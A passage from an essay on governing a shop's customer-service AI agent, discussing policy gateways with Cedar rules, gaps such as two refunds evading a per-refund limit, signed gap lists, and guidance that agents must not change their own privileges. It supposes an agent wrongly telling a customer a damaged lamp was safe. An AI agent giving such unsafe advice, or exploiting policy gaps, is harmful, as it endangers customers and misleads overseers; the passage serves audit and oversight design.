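One objection is that an organisation can present a narrow technical check as approval of the whole system. Suppose the shop tells a regulator, "Our gateway checks every tool call against an approved policy." This could be true even though the policy can't check whether a complaint is justified and doesn't cover the agent's advice in the chat. If a customer gets an electric shock after the agent said a damaged lamp was safe, thousands of correct log entries don't justify that advice.

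Companies still have a reason to collect such records, which can help them defend themselves even without giving a full picture of their agents. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises them to "proactively build defensible records of risk mitigation".

Both views can be right about the same shop. The R2 rule makes the limit on a single refund testable and leaves R5 as hard to test as before. The problem arises when the shop treats test results for rules like R2 as evidence that it also satisfies statements like R5. A team might even leave statements like R5 out of its reviews because they make the policy look incomplete, though this is a guess about incentives, unsupported by measurements.

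The shop can guard against this by having the agent's owner sign the list of gaps together with the policy. Suppose a customer then receives 120 dollars in two refunds on one order. The signed list would show that the owner knew the gate couldn't enforce a limit on the total and launched the agent anyway. The shop could hardly blame the software for a gap its own staff had accepted, though the list wouldn't settle who is legally liable.

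It also matters who wrote the rules. The title of the Stanford commentary warns against letting the agent write the policy, but the text never explains who should. Under the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and agents must not change their own privileges.

A language model can draft Cedar rules for a person to approve and still satisfy both recommendations, because it is separate from the agent. But if the person signs without reading the draft, the limit on the agent's refunds in effect comes from a model, even though the record shows human approval. An auditor can check for this by asking the approver to explain what the R2 rule does when a customer requests a second refund on the same order.
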